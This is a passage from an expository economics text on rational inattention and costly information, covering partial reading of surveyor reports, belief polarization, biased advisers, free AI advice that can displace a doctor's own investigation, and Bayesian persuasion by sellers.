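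Dean calls the result *locally invariant posteriors*. Two people with different priors, both between the humps, choose different signals but have the same two possible posteriors. The prior affects only how likely each one is. In Vaccari's model, by contrast, if two people read the same pages, the one with the stronger prior always ends up with the stronger posterior.

If λ is 1/ln 4, or about 0.72, each bit costs half a unit of payoff, e^(1/λ) is 4, and the two final beliefs are 0.8 and 0.2. For any starting belief between these two values, the agent's guess is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as for a reader of a body of evidence with an accuracy of 0.8. Her gain from learning is therefore 0.8 minus her initial confidence, which is Vaccari's formula for the willingness to pay, although the cost and content of the learning differ.

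| Belief in A before learning | Gain | Cost of the signal she designs | How often it recognises A | How often it recognises B | What the body would cost at the same price per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.139 | 80% | 80% | 0.139 |
| 0.61 | 0.191 | 0.122 | 90% | 65% | 0.133 |
| 0.70 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 95% | 44% | 0.118 |
| 0.78 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 99% | 13% | 0.098 |

For the undecided agent in the top row, the best possible signal is the body of the report. As her belief moves away from one half, the best signal becomes more lopsided.

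### High's ideal surveyor

After the favourable summary, High's belief is 7/9, or about 0.78. At half a unit per bit, the body would cost her 0.098, more than four times what she would gain from it. The signal she would design for herself costs 0.021 and gains her 0.022.

| | Body of the report | Signal High would design |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a sound house | 80% | 99% |
| Recognises a defective house | 80% | 13% |
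| Belief after a good result | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Belief after a bad result | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Chance of a right choice | 80% | 80% |
| Cost | c for everyone | 0.021 at this belief |

Suppose High faces 135 houses like this one, 105 sound and 30 defective. If she looks no further, she buys them all and is right 105 times. If she reads every body, she refuses 21 sound houses and buys 6 defective ones, so she is right 108 times. With her own signal, she refuses only five houses, four defective and one sound, and buys the other 26 defective ones, so she is again right 108 times.

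The signal is like asking the surveyor whether anything in the house is so bad that she should walk away. He says yes for about one house in 27, and he is right four times in five. Most of the time, the body of the survey report only makes her surer about a house she was going to buy anyway. Sims's agent never gathers information to distinguish two results that would lead her to the same choice.

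High's net gain is only 0.001, so a Sims agent at 0.78 is barely better off than a reader who stops after the summary. The gap is wider at 0.70, where an agent gains 0.100 from learning and pays 0.080 for a signal of her own design, but would refuse to read the body at a cost of 0.118.

Buying 26 bad houses to avoid refusing 20 more good ones would be reckless if buying a defective house were the worse mistake, but High would then design a different signal. Suppose, as in the earlier variation, that she loses 1.4 by buying a defective house and 0.6 by refusing a sound one. Starting from a belief of 0.78 that the house is sound, she designs a signal that catches 71 per cent of defects and passes 87 per cent of sound houses, and her final belief is either 0.91 or 0.40. With the fixed report, she could respond to such a change only by choosing whether to read it.

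This lopsidedness can be unfair in hiring. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe an employer who decides how closely to examine an applicant after seeing the applicant's group. With the numbers in the table, a good applicant from a group in which the employer thinks 78 per cent are good gets the job 99 times in 100. An equally good applicant from a group in which the employer thinks 22 per cent are good gets it 13 times in 100, because the employer looks only for signs of something exceptional. If the employer had to read a full file of accuracy 0.8 on everybody, both would have an 80 per cent chance. Researchers call this unequal scrutiny attention discrimination. It amplifies the effect of the employer's initial opinion, even if that opinion is wrong.

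The chance of each guess also has a simple formula, which Matějka and McKay derived. If the agent guesses A with probability P(A) overall, then when A is true she guesses it with probability

P(A)e^(1/λ) / [P(A)e^(1/λ) + P(B)].

For High, P(A) is 26/27 and the formula gives 104/105, or 99 per cent. The formula is the logit model that economists had long used to describe people who choose with random errors, with the weights P(A) and P(B) added. High behaves as though guessing A earned her a bonus of 2.35 on top of the payoff of 1 for being right. An economist who fitted an ordinary logit to her choices would mistake the bonus for a fixed taste, but it comes from her prior and would change with it.

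### A price or a capacity

An undecided agent who pays half a unit per bit takes in 0.28 bits. An undecided agent with a fixed capacity of 0.28 bits does the same, so we cannot tell them apart from a single decision, but we can by changing the stakes. If the reward for a right guess rises from 1 to 2, the agent who pays per bit takes in more and is right 94 per cent of the time, while the one with a fixed capacity stays at 80 per cent. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, report that people become more accurate in most perceptual tasks when they stand to gain more, which counts against a fixed capacity.

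The two agents also behave differently when they start with a strong opinion. The agent who pays per bit stops learning once she is 80 per cent sure. The agent with a fixed capacity has no reason to leave any of it unused, because using it is free. If she starts out 78 per cent sure, she uses all 0.28 bits and is then right 89 per cent of the time. If she starts out more than about 95 per cent sure, her remaining uncertainty is smaller than her capacity, so she can find out the truth for certain. Only the version with a price therefore predicts that people with firm views don't look any further.

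Vaccari's reader partly resembles each. She chooses whether to read the body, but however high the stakes, it is right only 80 per cent of the time and she has nothing else to read.

### Ignoring some things altogether

Vaccari's agent can skip part of the evidence because it comes in two parts, with a single cost for examining the second. Kőszegi and Matějka (2018) show in *An Attention-Based Theory of Mental Accounting* that Sims's agent often ignores some questions completely, even though her evidence is not divided this way and she could learn a little about everything.

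In their first example, a person must decide how much to spend on dinners and on films, and is unsure how much she wants either. Her tastes for the two are independent, each with a variance of 1. She has time to think about only one thing, which can be her taste for dinners, her taste for films, her total appetite for both, or which one she prefers. Suppose the two are fairly close substitutes, with a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Thinking about which she prefers is worth 1 to her, thinking about one of the tastes is worth 2/3, and thinking about the total is worth 1/3. She therefore thinks about which she prefers and not about how much to spend altogether, so her total spending stays fixed. She behaves as if she had an entertainment budget, although her preferences don't include one.

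If the two goods are complements, with a substitutability of −0.5, the values of the total and the preference swap. She then thinks only about how much to have in total and always takes equal amounts of each.

In their full model she can obtain any signal she likes at a Shannon cost. Each combination of tastes has an importance, Λ, which is the payoff she loses per unit of variance in her belief about it. She learns about a combination until the remaining variance is down to

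λ/(2Λ),

and if the variance was no larger than that to begin with, she learns nothing about it. For the two substitutes, Λ is 1 for the preference between them and 1/3 for the total. When λ is above 2, she thinks about neither. When it is between 2/3 and 2, she thinks only about which she prefers, and when it is below 2/3, she thinks about both. At a λ of 1, for instance, she halves the variance of her belief about the preference and leaves the total alone.

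The Shannon cost helps explain why. Halving a variance lowers entropy by the same amount whatever the variance describes, so the first bit of learning costs the same for every question. But its value differs across questions, and she learns nothing about those where it is worth less than it costs. Kőszegi and Matějka regard this as a virtue of the cost function, since the selectivity cannot come from an assumption that some things are harder to learn. They also point out that what she learns about depends on how tastes vary together. If liking dinners nearly always goes with liking films, she learns little by comparing them and is better off thinking about the total.

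Kőszegi and Matějka's agent does not supply a foundation for partial reading, because she and High ignore different sorts of things. The summary and the body of the surveyor's report are two pieces of evidence on one question, whereas the split between dinners and films and the total are separate questions. Their theory would explain why a buyer reads the chapters on the roof and the drains but skips the one on window catches, where a mistake would cost her little. It would not explain why she stops after a summary that covers everything. The relevant result for that is the pair of limits in Sims's model, 0.2 and 0.8, beyond which she learns nothing.

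### Shared mistakes and private ones

*Information Choice Technologies* (Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp, 2012) compares four ways in which economists have modelled the choice of information. In the first, the agent pays a fixed cost and sees the state exactly. In the second, rational inattention, all the information is available, but each person's limited processing adds her own noise. In the third, people buy copies of the same public signal, which may contain an error shared by everyone who buys it. In the fourth, signals combine common and private errors. The paper matches each model to a kind of data. A fixed cost suits a bank balance or an election result, which takes some effort to look up but which nobody misreads. Rational inattention better suits the probability of a financial crisis, about which reasonable people with the same figures reach different conclusions.

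Vaccari's model does not fit exactly into any of these. It has the all-or-nothing price of the first, but the information the agent buys can be wrong. It is closest to the public signal, since everyone who reads the body of the report reads the same words. Hellwig and colleagues use a newspaper as their example, where the reader chooses how much to read.

Whether mistakes are shared matters when there is more than one reader. Suppose a thousand buyers have no opinion about a house. If they all read the body, they are all right four times in five and all wrong otherwise. If they are Sims agents at half a unit per bit, about 800 are right and 200 are wrong every time. An outsider who polled the Sims agents would learn the state of the house almost for certain, but polling the buyers who read the body would reveal no more than asking one of them.

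Sims's rational inattention also changes how often people polarize. If High and Low start from 0.7 and 0.3 without the summary, and both are Sims agents with independent errors, each ends at 0.8 or 0.2. They end at the same belief 45 per cent of the time. The other 55 per cent of the time they move in opposite directions and end 0.6 apart, nearly always with High at 0.8 and Low at 0.2. Vaccari's upper limit of one half does not apply, because two Sims agents have no common report. Their average gap still falls, from 0.40 to 0.33.

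When people also care about what others do, a fixed cost can produce two self-sustaining outcomes. Hellwig and colleagues study agents who want their actions to be close to both the true state and the average action. Suppose the state has a variance of 1 and both aims count equally. Knowing the state is worth 0.25 if nobody else learns it and 1 if everybody else does. At any cost between these figures, it makes sense to learn the state only if the others do. With rational inattention there is only one outcome, because each person adjusts the precision of her signal smoothly instead of choosing between learning everything and learning nothing. High and Low bet independently, so the problem never arises for them, but it could for investors deciding whether to read the accounts of a company whose price depends on what other investors think.

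Some evidence comes in only one form. Maćkowiak and colleagues repeat Sims's example of a prospector who must drill a test well to find out whether there is oil underground. He cannot get a cheaper, lopsided signal, so a model with a fixed cost of observation describes his problem better. They think the flexible model works best for decisions that people make repeatedly and with plenty of information. A personnel manager who goes through hundreds of CVs a day knows which lines to look at. Someone who buys a house two or three times in her life probably does not know which question to ask the surveyor, but High's ideal signal assumes that she does. The two-part model may be more realistic for her, though she can still use the index.

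Another weakness of the Shannon cost is that it ignores how similar the states are. Dean gives an example in which an agent must tell state 1 from state 2, and the experimenter then splits state 2 into two versions with identical payoffs. The formula predicts no change in her accuracy. It also treats telling 49 red balls out of 100 from 51 as no harder than telling 10 from 90, when the payoffs and probabilities are the same. Maćkowiak and colleagues defend this for someone who can ask a person who knows which colour is more common, but not for someone who has to look at the balls. *Modeling information acquisition* proposes an alternative in which the agent first learns which group of similar states contains the true one and then which state within the group it is, with a separate cost for each step. Dean and Neligh (2017), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, also report laboratory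 results that go against the Shannon formula but support the wider idea that people adjust their attention to incentives.

### Seeking agreement and losing interest

In Vaccari's example, High examines the second part closely only when the first part contradicts what she believes. Under Sims's rules, her ideal signal nearly always supports what she believes. Starting from a 0.78 probability that the house is sound, she expects the signal to favour the house 26 times in 27. Even if the house is defective, the signal favours it 87 per cent of the time.

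These two observations are compatible because the first concerns how much the agent learns and the second concerns the kind of signal she picks. The Sims agent also learns more after contrary news. If the summary is unfavourable and brings her probability of High to 0.61, she spends 0.122 on information instead of 0.021.

Nimark and Sundaresan (2019), in *Inattention and belief polarization*, name both tendencies. Under the *confirmation effect*, agents choose signals that are more likely to reinforce what they already believe. Under the *complacency effect*, agents with more precise beliefs choose less informative signals, and completely uninformative ones if their beliefs are precise enough. Together, the effects can split agents who start out identical into two groups at opposite ends of the range of beliefs.

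The split among the thousand undecided buyers can last. After one round of learning, about 800 of them give the truth a probability of 0.8 and about 200 give it 0.2. Each buyer's belief is now exactly at one of the humps, so nobody learns more if the same opportunity comes round again on the same terms. The 200 who are wrong have no more reason to continue than the 800 who are right, because all of them are 80 per cent sure. In an earlier version under the same title, Nimark (2018) emphasised that agents may stop updating for good and so disagree permanently. The buyers began with the same belief, payoffs and information costs, and only luck separated them. In *The Status Quo and Belief Polarization of Inattentive Agents*, Novák, Matveenko and Ravaioli (2024) find that people with the same initial beliefs may also polarize because they value the status quo differently.

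Nimark and Sundaresan find that the complacency effect holds throughout when the cost of a signal is proportional to its *channel capacity*, but not when it is proportional to the fall in entropy. Channel capacity is the most information that a signal could give anybody, whatever her starting belief. The fall in entropy also depends on the starting belief of the person who receives the signal.

The body of the report has a capacity of 0.28 bits, so at half a unit per bit of capacity it would cost everyone 0.139. Under the Shannon cost, it costs 0.139 to an undecided reader, 0.098 to High after a favourable summary, and only 0.028 to somebody who is already 95 per cent sure. This discount probably explains the difference between the two results. Confident people have less to gain from information, but the Shannon cost is also lower for them, so without the discount they lose interest sooner.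 The lopsided signal that High would design at 0.78 gains her 0.022. It costs her 0.021 by the fall in entropy and 0.025 by capacity, so she would acquire it only under the first measure.

Nimark argues that a cost based on capacity can be the more natural one, and that seems right for the surveyor's report. A buyer who is nearly sure takes as long to read forty pages as one who is not. The Shannon cost would make sense only if the surveyor could recode the report for each reader, sending the confident buyer a single line confirming her view. Vaccari's fixed processing cost resembles capacity in that it doesn't depend on how sure the reader already is.

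### Choosing an adviser

Economists were studying people who choose evidence that suits their opinions well before the Shannon cost. In Calvert's 1985 model, mentioned earlier, a Bayesian decision-maker chooses among sources of imperfect advice. According to Vaccari's summary, the best choice may be a biased adviser, and which one depends on the decision-maker's prior. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, explains why such a preference is reasonable when advice is coarse, meaning that a detailed judgement reaches the listener as a bare recommendation.

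Suppose that a surveyor privately gives each house one of four grades, with these probabilities.

| Grade | If the house is sound | If it is defective |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fairly good | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fairly bad | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Very bad | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The surveyor tells the client only "buy" or "don't buy". A strict surveyor says "buy" only for the top grade, a neutral one for the top two, and a lenient one for everything except the bottom grade. High's belief starts at 0.78 and falls to 0.70 if the strict surveyor says "don't buy", or to 0.60 if the neutral one does. She would buy the house in either case, so their advice is worthless to her. Because the lenient surveyor rarely says "don't buy", hearing it from him lowers her belief to 0.47, and she refuses the house. His advice is worth 0.011 to her, the same as being told the grade itself, since only the bottom grade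 could change her mind.

High should therefore hire the lenient surveyor, who shares her optimism. She allows for his leniency, so she isn't fooling herself, but he will say "buy" five times in six, and when he does her belief will rise to 0.84. For the same reason, a pessimist with a belief of 0.22 should hire the strict surveyor, who will usually confirm her pessimism. Half the time, whatever the true state of the house, both surveyors will give it one of the two middle grades. The lenient one will then say "buy" and the strict one "don't buy", so High's belief will rise to 0.84 and the pessimist's will fall to 0.16, although their surveyors made the same judgement of the house.

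The lenient surveyor is a rough version of the signal High would design for herself under Sims's rules, but she has to choose from the surveyors available. Unlike two readers of a single report, High and the pessimist polarize even though each has listened to everything her own surveyor said.

Suen argues that biased advice slows learning and that the bias can last forever if information is costly. Once the lenient surveyor has told High to buy, two such surveyors in a row would have to say "don't buy" to change her mind. Unless their advice is very cheap, she stops asking. The lenient surveyor passes six in ten of the defective houses he sees, and the buyers of those houses have no reason to consult anyone else.

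## When a free first part makes decisions worse

The lenient surveyor's clients stop asking because his advice has made them sure enough to act. A free summary can do the same to a buyer who would otherwise have paid for better information, and she may then choose wrongly more often than if she had never seen the summary.

Suppose a buyer has no opinion about a house, so her prior is 0.5. The body of the surveyor's report has an accuracy of 0.8 and costs 0.1 to read. Without a summary, reading the body raises her chance of a right choice from 50 to 80 per cent, so she reads it and expects a payoff of 0.70 after the cost. Now the surveyor adds a free summary with an accuracy of 0.75. After reading it, she is 75 per cent sure of the right choice. The body would add only 0.05 to her chance of being right, which is less than it costs to read, so she skips it and is right 75 per cent of the time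 instead of 80.

| Accuracy of the free summary | Reads the body? | How often she is right | Payoff after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | Yes | 80% | 0.70 |
| 0.65 | Yes | 80% | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | No | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | No | 85% | 0.85 |

The last column never falls. The buyer could always ignore the summary, read the body for 0.1 and expect 0.70 as before, so Good's argument still holds for her expected payoff. But her choices can become less accurate, because she is willing to give up some accuracy to save an evening. She loses the most accuracy when the summary is just good enough to stop her reading the body. If the summary's accuracy is slightly above 0.7, she is right about ten percentage points less often than with no summary. The loss can never exceed the reading cost she saves, since otherwise she would have kept reading.

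If the buyer is the only person affected, the summary makes her better off, even though she makes the right choice less often. But suppose she is choosing a house for her parents, who will live with a mistake and gain nothing from the time she saves. If a right choice is worth s to them, the summary lowers their expected payoff by 0.05s and raises hers by 0.05. It does more harm than good when s is above 1, that is, when they have more at stake than she takes into account.

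### A test for free advice

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study this problem for advice from AI systems, such as a computed risk score that a doctor sees before deciding whether to order tests. They judge the advice by the payoff from the final decision and leave out the cost of learning, because the effort is often hard for an outsider to observe. After seeing the advice, the doctor can design any signal she likes, as in Sims's model. The signal's cost is the expected fall in some measure of her uncertainty, and the Shannon cost is one example.

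Let G(q) be the expected payoff from her final decision if she starts from the belief q and then learns in the way that is best for her after costs. Free advice can make her decisions worse on average if and only if G is not convex. The advice moves her from her prior to one of several beliefs that average out to it. If G is convex, Jensen's inequality applies as it did in Good's proof, so the average of G after the advice is at least as high as G at the prior. If G is not convex, there are two beliefs at which the average of G is lower than its value at some belief in between, and advice that moved her from the belief in between to one or other of the two would make her decisions worse on average.

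The house buyer does not meet this condition. Her G is 0.8 for any belief between 0.3 and 0.7, where she reads the body, and equals her confidence everywhere else. G therefore drops from 0.8 to 0.7 at the point where she stops reading. The summary moves her belief from 0.5 to either 0.25 or 0.75, which lowers G from 0.8 to 0.75.

A flexible learner facing the same two states has no such drop. When information costs half a unit of payoff per bit, she always ends at a belief of 0.2 or 0.8 if she starts between them. Her G is therefore flat at 0.8 between those beliefs and equals her confidence outside them, where she learns nothing. The flat part meets the rest of the curve at both ends, so G is convex. Without a summary, she pays 0.139 for a signal that makes her right 80 per cent of the time. After a free summary of accuracy 0.75, she pays 0.045 to reach the same accuracy.

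Chen and colleagues prove that with two states, free advice never lowers the expected payoff from the final decision, whatever the actions, the payoffs and the measure of uncertainty. In that case, beliefs lie on a line. Wherever the agent learns, her belief moves to one end or the other of some stretch of that line, so G on that stretch is a straight line joining the values of V at its ends. V is convex, and replacing part of a convex curve with such a line leaves it convex, so G is convex too.

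The theorem doesn't cover the house buyer because she cannot tailor what she reads. Someone who is 75 per cent sure needs only a small, low-cost signal to become 80 per cent sure, but the buyer must read all forty pages or none. The problem would remain if the price were not fixed. At half a unit per bit, the body would cost her 0.139 without the summary, and she would read it. After the summary, it would cost 0.106 for a gain of 0.05, and she would still stop at 75 per cent. Dividing the body into short sections, each with its own small cost, would bring her closer to the flexible learner.

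### Advice that stops useful learning

With three states, even a flexible learner can make worse decisions after free advice. In Chen and colleagues' example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may be at low risk (probability 0.3), severely ill (0.1) or liable to be harmed by the treatment (0.6). The payoff from not treating is always 0. The payoff from treating is 1 for a low-risk patient, 3 for a severely ill one and −3 for one the treatment would harm. Learning has a Shannon cost of about 0.69 per bit.

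Without advice, the doctor examines everybody, catching most of the severe patients and nearly half of the low-risk ones. Then she gets an AI system that identifies severe cases perfectly, and she treats those patients at once. For each remaining patient, treatment is twice as likely to harm as to help, and finding out which isn't worth the effort, so she sends them home unexamined. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients.

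| | Payoff from treating each | Treated without the AI system | Treated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 low-risk patients | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| 600 whom treatment harms | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| 100 severe patients | 3 | 86 | 100 |
| Total payoff from decisions | | 364 | 300 |
| Cost of the doctor's learning | | 244 | 0 |

With the system, another 14 severe patients are treated and 9 people are spared a harmful treatment, but 133 low-risk patients lose a treatment that would have helped them. The payoff from decisions falls by 17.6 per cent, while the doctor's payoff after costs rises from 120 to 300.

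Her examination separated patients whom the treatment would help from those whom it would harm, and the severe patients, who had the most to gain, were most of the reason it was worth doing. Once the AI system has identified them, the examination is no longer worth doing for the low-risk patients alone. This cannot happen with two states, because there is only one distinction to learn.

Chen and colleagues show that the loss remains when the numbers change slightly. The learning cost would have to fall by about 7 per cent before the doctor examined any of the remaining patients again. The example does depend on advice that settles one question completely and gives no information about the other. Advice that also separated some of the low-risk patients from those at risk of harm would do better. Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating such a system should record follow-up tests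 and searches as well as final decisions. That seems sensible, because an evaluator who checked only the severe cases would find that the system had raised the share treated from 86 to 100 per cent.

Advice can also redirect learning without stopping it. In another of their examples, a doctor sorts patients into four categories. Correctly identifying a case in any of the three serious categories is worth 30, and correctly identifying a routine case is worth 5. Learning costs 100 for each unit of entropy (in natural logarithms). The prior is 0.62 for the routine category and about 0.127 for each of the others. Without advice, the doctor never calls a case routine and puts all her effort into telling the serious categories apart. Her decisions are worth 4.594 on average.

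The advice then gives the routine category a probability of 0.7 four times in five, and 0.3 otherwise. After the more common message, she calls 85 per cent of cases routine. Those decisions are worth 3.59 on average, whereas her old method would have earned 3.63 in the same cases, with more effort. Averaged over both messages, her decisions are worth 4.567. The loss is only about 0.6 per cent, so the example mainly shows that such a loss is possible. Chen and colleagues also prove that when the task is to name the right category and attention has a Shannon cost, no such loss can occur with three categories, or with any number if they are all equally important.

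More informative advice can still make decisions worse. Whenever a piece of advice does harm, Chen and colleagues can construct a series of increasingly informative signals along which decisions first get worse and then better. They start with no advice and give the harmful advice with increasing probability until it is certain. They then replace it with the whole truth, again with increasing probability. The figures in the house buyer's table follow the same pattern, falling from 80 to 75 per cent and then rising to 85.

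### When the agent loses too

In these examples the agent gains from advice that worsens her decisions. With a Shannon cost or a fixed processing cost, free advice can never leave her worse off overall, since she could always follow the plan she would have followed without it. Under some other measures of uncertainty that reasoning fails, because the same test can cost more from one belief than from another, and she cannot return to the belief she held before the advice. In a treatment example from Chen and colleagues, which uses a quadratic measure of uncertainty, free advice lowers the doctor's decision payoff from 1.113 to 0.863 and her payoff after costs from 0.629 to 0.496.

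This result depends on taking the cost formula literally. A surveyor's report doesn't become longer when its reader hears some news, so the fixed cost seems more realistic for documents and paid tests. It is harder to say which cost suits mental effort, because news that raises new doubts might well make the rest of the evidence harder to think through.

The free part may also take some effort to understand. Chen and colleagues show that advice can still make decisions worse when people choose how closely to attend to it, because the doctor attends to the advice to save herself work. Making advice easier to understand can even lower the quality of decisions. In one of their numerical examples, decisions are worth 3.71 without advice and 3.47 with advice that takes no effort to interpret. When the advice takes moderate effort, they are worth 3.45, because the person gets less out of it but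 still does little investigation of her own. When interpreting the advice takes enough effort, she ignores it and the value returns to 3.71.

### Advice that makes people work harder

Free information does not always reduce effort. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, study a person who receives a machine's prediction and can then learn more at a Shannon cost. There are two states and two actions, and a correct choice is worth the same in either state. In their main model, one machine result reveals the state with certainty, and the other only shifts the person's belief.

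Suppose 15 patients in every 100 have a disease, and a hurried doctor pays half a unit per bit to learn about each one. Her prior of 0.15 is below 0.2, the threshold under which she learns nothing, so she treats nobody and is right 85 times in 100. Now suppose a machine first clears 70 of the healthy patients with certainty. Half of the remaining 30 are ill, so the doctor has good reason to examine them. She judges 24 of them correctly, which brings the total to 94 right decisions in 100. She misses 3 ill patients instead of 15, but she also treats 3 healthy patients, where before she treated none.

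Both features can occur in the model more generally. *Human and Machine* reports that the machine always improves overall accuracy but may increase some kinds of error, such as false positives, and can lead people to make more effort when they are most constrained, for instance by time pressure. By contrast, an unhurried doctor with a learning cost of about 0.24 per bit would examine patients even without the machine and be right 95 times in 100. With the same machine, she would be right more than 98 times in 100, and her total effort would fall by a third because most of the healthy patients would no longer need her attention.

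Boyacı and colleagues prove that the doctor's effort never rises if the machine's unsettled result leaves her surer than she was at the start. If it leaves her less sure, her effort rises once her cost of learning is high enough, unless it is so high that she wouldn't examine anybody with or without the machine. They also prove that accuracy still improves when neither result settles the matter. Chen and colleagues' two-state theorem includes these accuracy results as a special case, but it concerns the total payoff, which can improve even if more patients are treated needlessly.

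### Deterring, diverting and encouraging

Cheng's 2023 paper *Deterrence, diversion, and encouragement* studies free information that arrives before a person chooses what else to learn. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) summarizes the paper as showing that such information can deter, divert or encourage costly learning. According to Chen and colleagues, Cheng studies how the free signal affects which further learning is feasible and its direction, whereas they study the decision that follows.

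In Vaccari's model, a free summary can deter a reader from reading the body or encourage her to read it, depending on the cost of reading. With a summary of accuracy 0.6, High reads the body only after bad news, whether the cost is 0.05 or 0.12, and is right 79 per cent of the time. Without the summary, she would always read the body at the lower cost and be right 80 per cent of the time. At the higher cost she would never read it and would be right 70 per cent of the time. A free summary is therefore most likely to worsen the choices of people who would otherwise read everything and to improve those of people who would otherwise read nothing.

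A free first part can divert the reader's attention only if there is something else to learn about, as in the example with four categories. That can't happen in Vaccari's model, where the reader has only one further thing to read.

A free first piece of evidence can encourage someone to pay for a second much more strongly when the two are useful only together. In Andreoni and Mylovanov's bet on whether two facts match, a clue to the second fact is worthless to somebody who knows nothing about the first. If she first gets a free clue to the first fact with an accuracy of 0.9, a clue to the second with an accuracy of 0.8 lets her bet correctly 74 per cent of the time instead of 50. She would therefore pay up to 0.24 for the second clue if a right bet paid 1. By contrast, the summary and the body of the surveyor's report partly replace each other.

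*Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* (2018) applies this idea to a whole community. People arrive one after another, and each chooses what kind of evidence to collect and adds a piece of it to a common stock. They may settle permanently on poor sources. For example, researchers working on depression may prefer existing methods to developing better brain imaging. Once low-resolution scans are common, however, improving them becomes more rewarding even for short-sighted researchers. If the best combination of sources has k members and a uniqueness condition holds, a policymaker can lead the community to that combination from any starting belief by publishing k − 1 sufficiently precise free signals.

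Delaying the free part doesn't necessarily prevent displacement. Suppose the undecided buyer knows she will get the summary, which has accuracy 0.75, but must decide beforehand whether to read the body. She can expect to be right 75 per cent of the time without the body and 80 per cent with it, so reading it still gains her only 0.05 and she declines. In the jar experiment by Aycinena and colleagues, only students whose evidence was evenly balanced reacted this way. The others bought more, so the researchers suggest that promising free information could draw out extra attention. A publisher who wanted people to read a report closely would need to know whether they already had an opinion.

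The agent's protection from loss also assumes that the price of the rest stays the same after she has seen the free part. A seller can choose the free part and the price of the rest, and *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) finds that free information then cannot benefit both the seller and the buyer.

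## Senders who know that readers may stop early

So far, whoever wrote the first part of the signal has had no interest in what the reader decides, but the seller of a house does. If he writes the summary, he has to consider whether it will make the buyer want the house and whether it will make her read the rest.

### Milk in glass bottles

*Rational Attitude Change by Reference Cues when Information Elaboration Requires Effort* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2018) uses the example of a milk producer who can bottle his milk in glass or plastic. Glass costs him more and doesn't improve the milk. A shopper sees the bottle without effort, and she knows how often products in each material turn out to be good. To learn more about this particular milk, she must read the label, look things up and think about what she finds.

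The bottle is the part of the signal that the shopper sees for free, and the facts about the milk are a part she must pay to read, with an accuracy of 1. Suppose she gains 1 from buying good milk, loses 1 from buying bad milk and gets 0 if she leaves it on the shelf. Her willingness to pay for the facts is 1 minus her confidence, as in Vaccari's model. If reading them costs her 0.2, she buys without reading when her belief that the milk is good is above 0.8, leaves the milk when her belief is below 0.2, and reads in between. With a reading cost of c, a gain of G from good milk and a loss of L from bad milk, the limits are c/G and 1 − c/L.

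The producer earns the same from a sale whether his milk is good or bad, and a sale is worth more to him than the glass costs. He therefore pays for glass only if it changes what the shopper does. If his milk is a tiny share of what she sees on the shelves, his choice doesn't affect her beliefs about either kind of bottle, and there are then four main cases.

| Good products in glass | Good products in plastic | Shopper who sees glass | Shopper who sees plastic | Good milk goes in | Bad milk goes in |
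|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | Buys unread | Leaves it | Glass | Glass |
| 60% | 15% | Reads | Leaves it | Glass | Plastic |
| 85% | 50% | Buys unread | Reads | Plastic | Glass |
| 70% | 50% | Reads | Reads | Plastic | Plastic |

In the top row, glass raises sales directly, because the shopper buys on the basis of the bottle. In the second row, it only persuades her to read the label, which helps the producer if his milk is good and wastes his money if it is bad. In the third row, glass discourages her from reading. If bad milk came in plastic, she would read the label and put the milk back, so its producer pays for glass to stop her. A producer with good milk is happy for her to read, so he saves money by using plastic. In standard economic models of costly signals, the bad producer can never be the only one who buys the expensive signal. That can happen here because the shopper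 can learn the truth by reading the label.

This trick works only if other firms sell good products in glass. Suppose that of every 100 products the shopper sees, other firms sell 45 in glass, of which 90 per cent are good, and 45 in plastic, of which half are good. The other ten are this producer's, half of them good. If he puts only his bad milk in glass, 81 per cent of glass products are good and she still buys without reading. If he instead sold 20 of the 100, and other firms sold 40 in each kind of bottle, only 72 per cent of glass products would be good and she would start reading. Glass would no longer help him, so he would go back to plastic. The average for glass would then recover, she would stop reading, and he would be tempted to use glass again, so no pattern would last. Bilancini and Boncinelli prove that a stable outcome almost always exists, and is the only one, if the shopper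 lumps each offer together with enough others. That condition seems plausible for an unfamiliar carton on a shelf but less so for a famous brand, whose buyers would soon learn what its glass bottles contained.

Higher stakes also protect the shopper. If she stood to gain or lose 2 instead of 1, she would read at any belief between 0.1 and 0.9, so she would still read after seeing the glass bottle, when her belief is 81 per cent. In an extension of the model, the producer can counter this by paying for a cue that excites her and makes it harder for her to think, which raises her cost of scrutiny. If that cost rose from 0.2 to 0.3, she would buy without reading at any belief above 0.7.

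### Designing the evidence

The milk producer can only choose between two ready-made cues. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a framework that the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow set out in 2011, the sender designs the evidence itself. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) describes the standard version. The sender first commits to a rule that fixes how likely each message is in each state, then learns the state and sends a message according to the rule. The receiver knows the rule, updates her belief by Bayes' rule and acts.

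Suppose a seller has 100 houses, 30 of them sound, and each buyer will buy if she thinks her house is at least as likely to be sound as defective. If a surveyor certified only the sound houses, the seller would sell 30. He does better by having the surveyor certify all 30 sound houses and 30 of the 70 defective ones. A buyer whose house is certified then thinks it is exactly as likely to be sound as defective, so she buys, and the seller sells 60. If the surveyor certified any more defective houses, nobody would buy. The buyers know how the surveyor chooses, but they gain nothing from the certificates, because they choose correctly 70 times in 100, as they would by refusing every house.

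The seller has to fix the rule in advance and keep to it after seeing the results. This reasonably describes a published grading standard, but not a seller who writes his own advertisement after looking round the house.

### Leaving nothing to find out

A buyer with a certificate and a belief of one half has good reason to investigate further. In *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 2023), Matysková and Montes (2021) let the buyer acquire any signal after seeing the sender's message, at a Shannon cost or another cost of the same general form. They prove that the sender always has an optimal policy after which the buyer learns nothing more.

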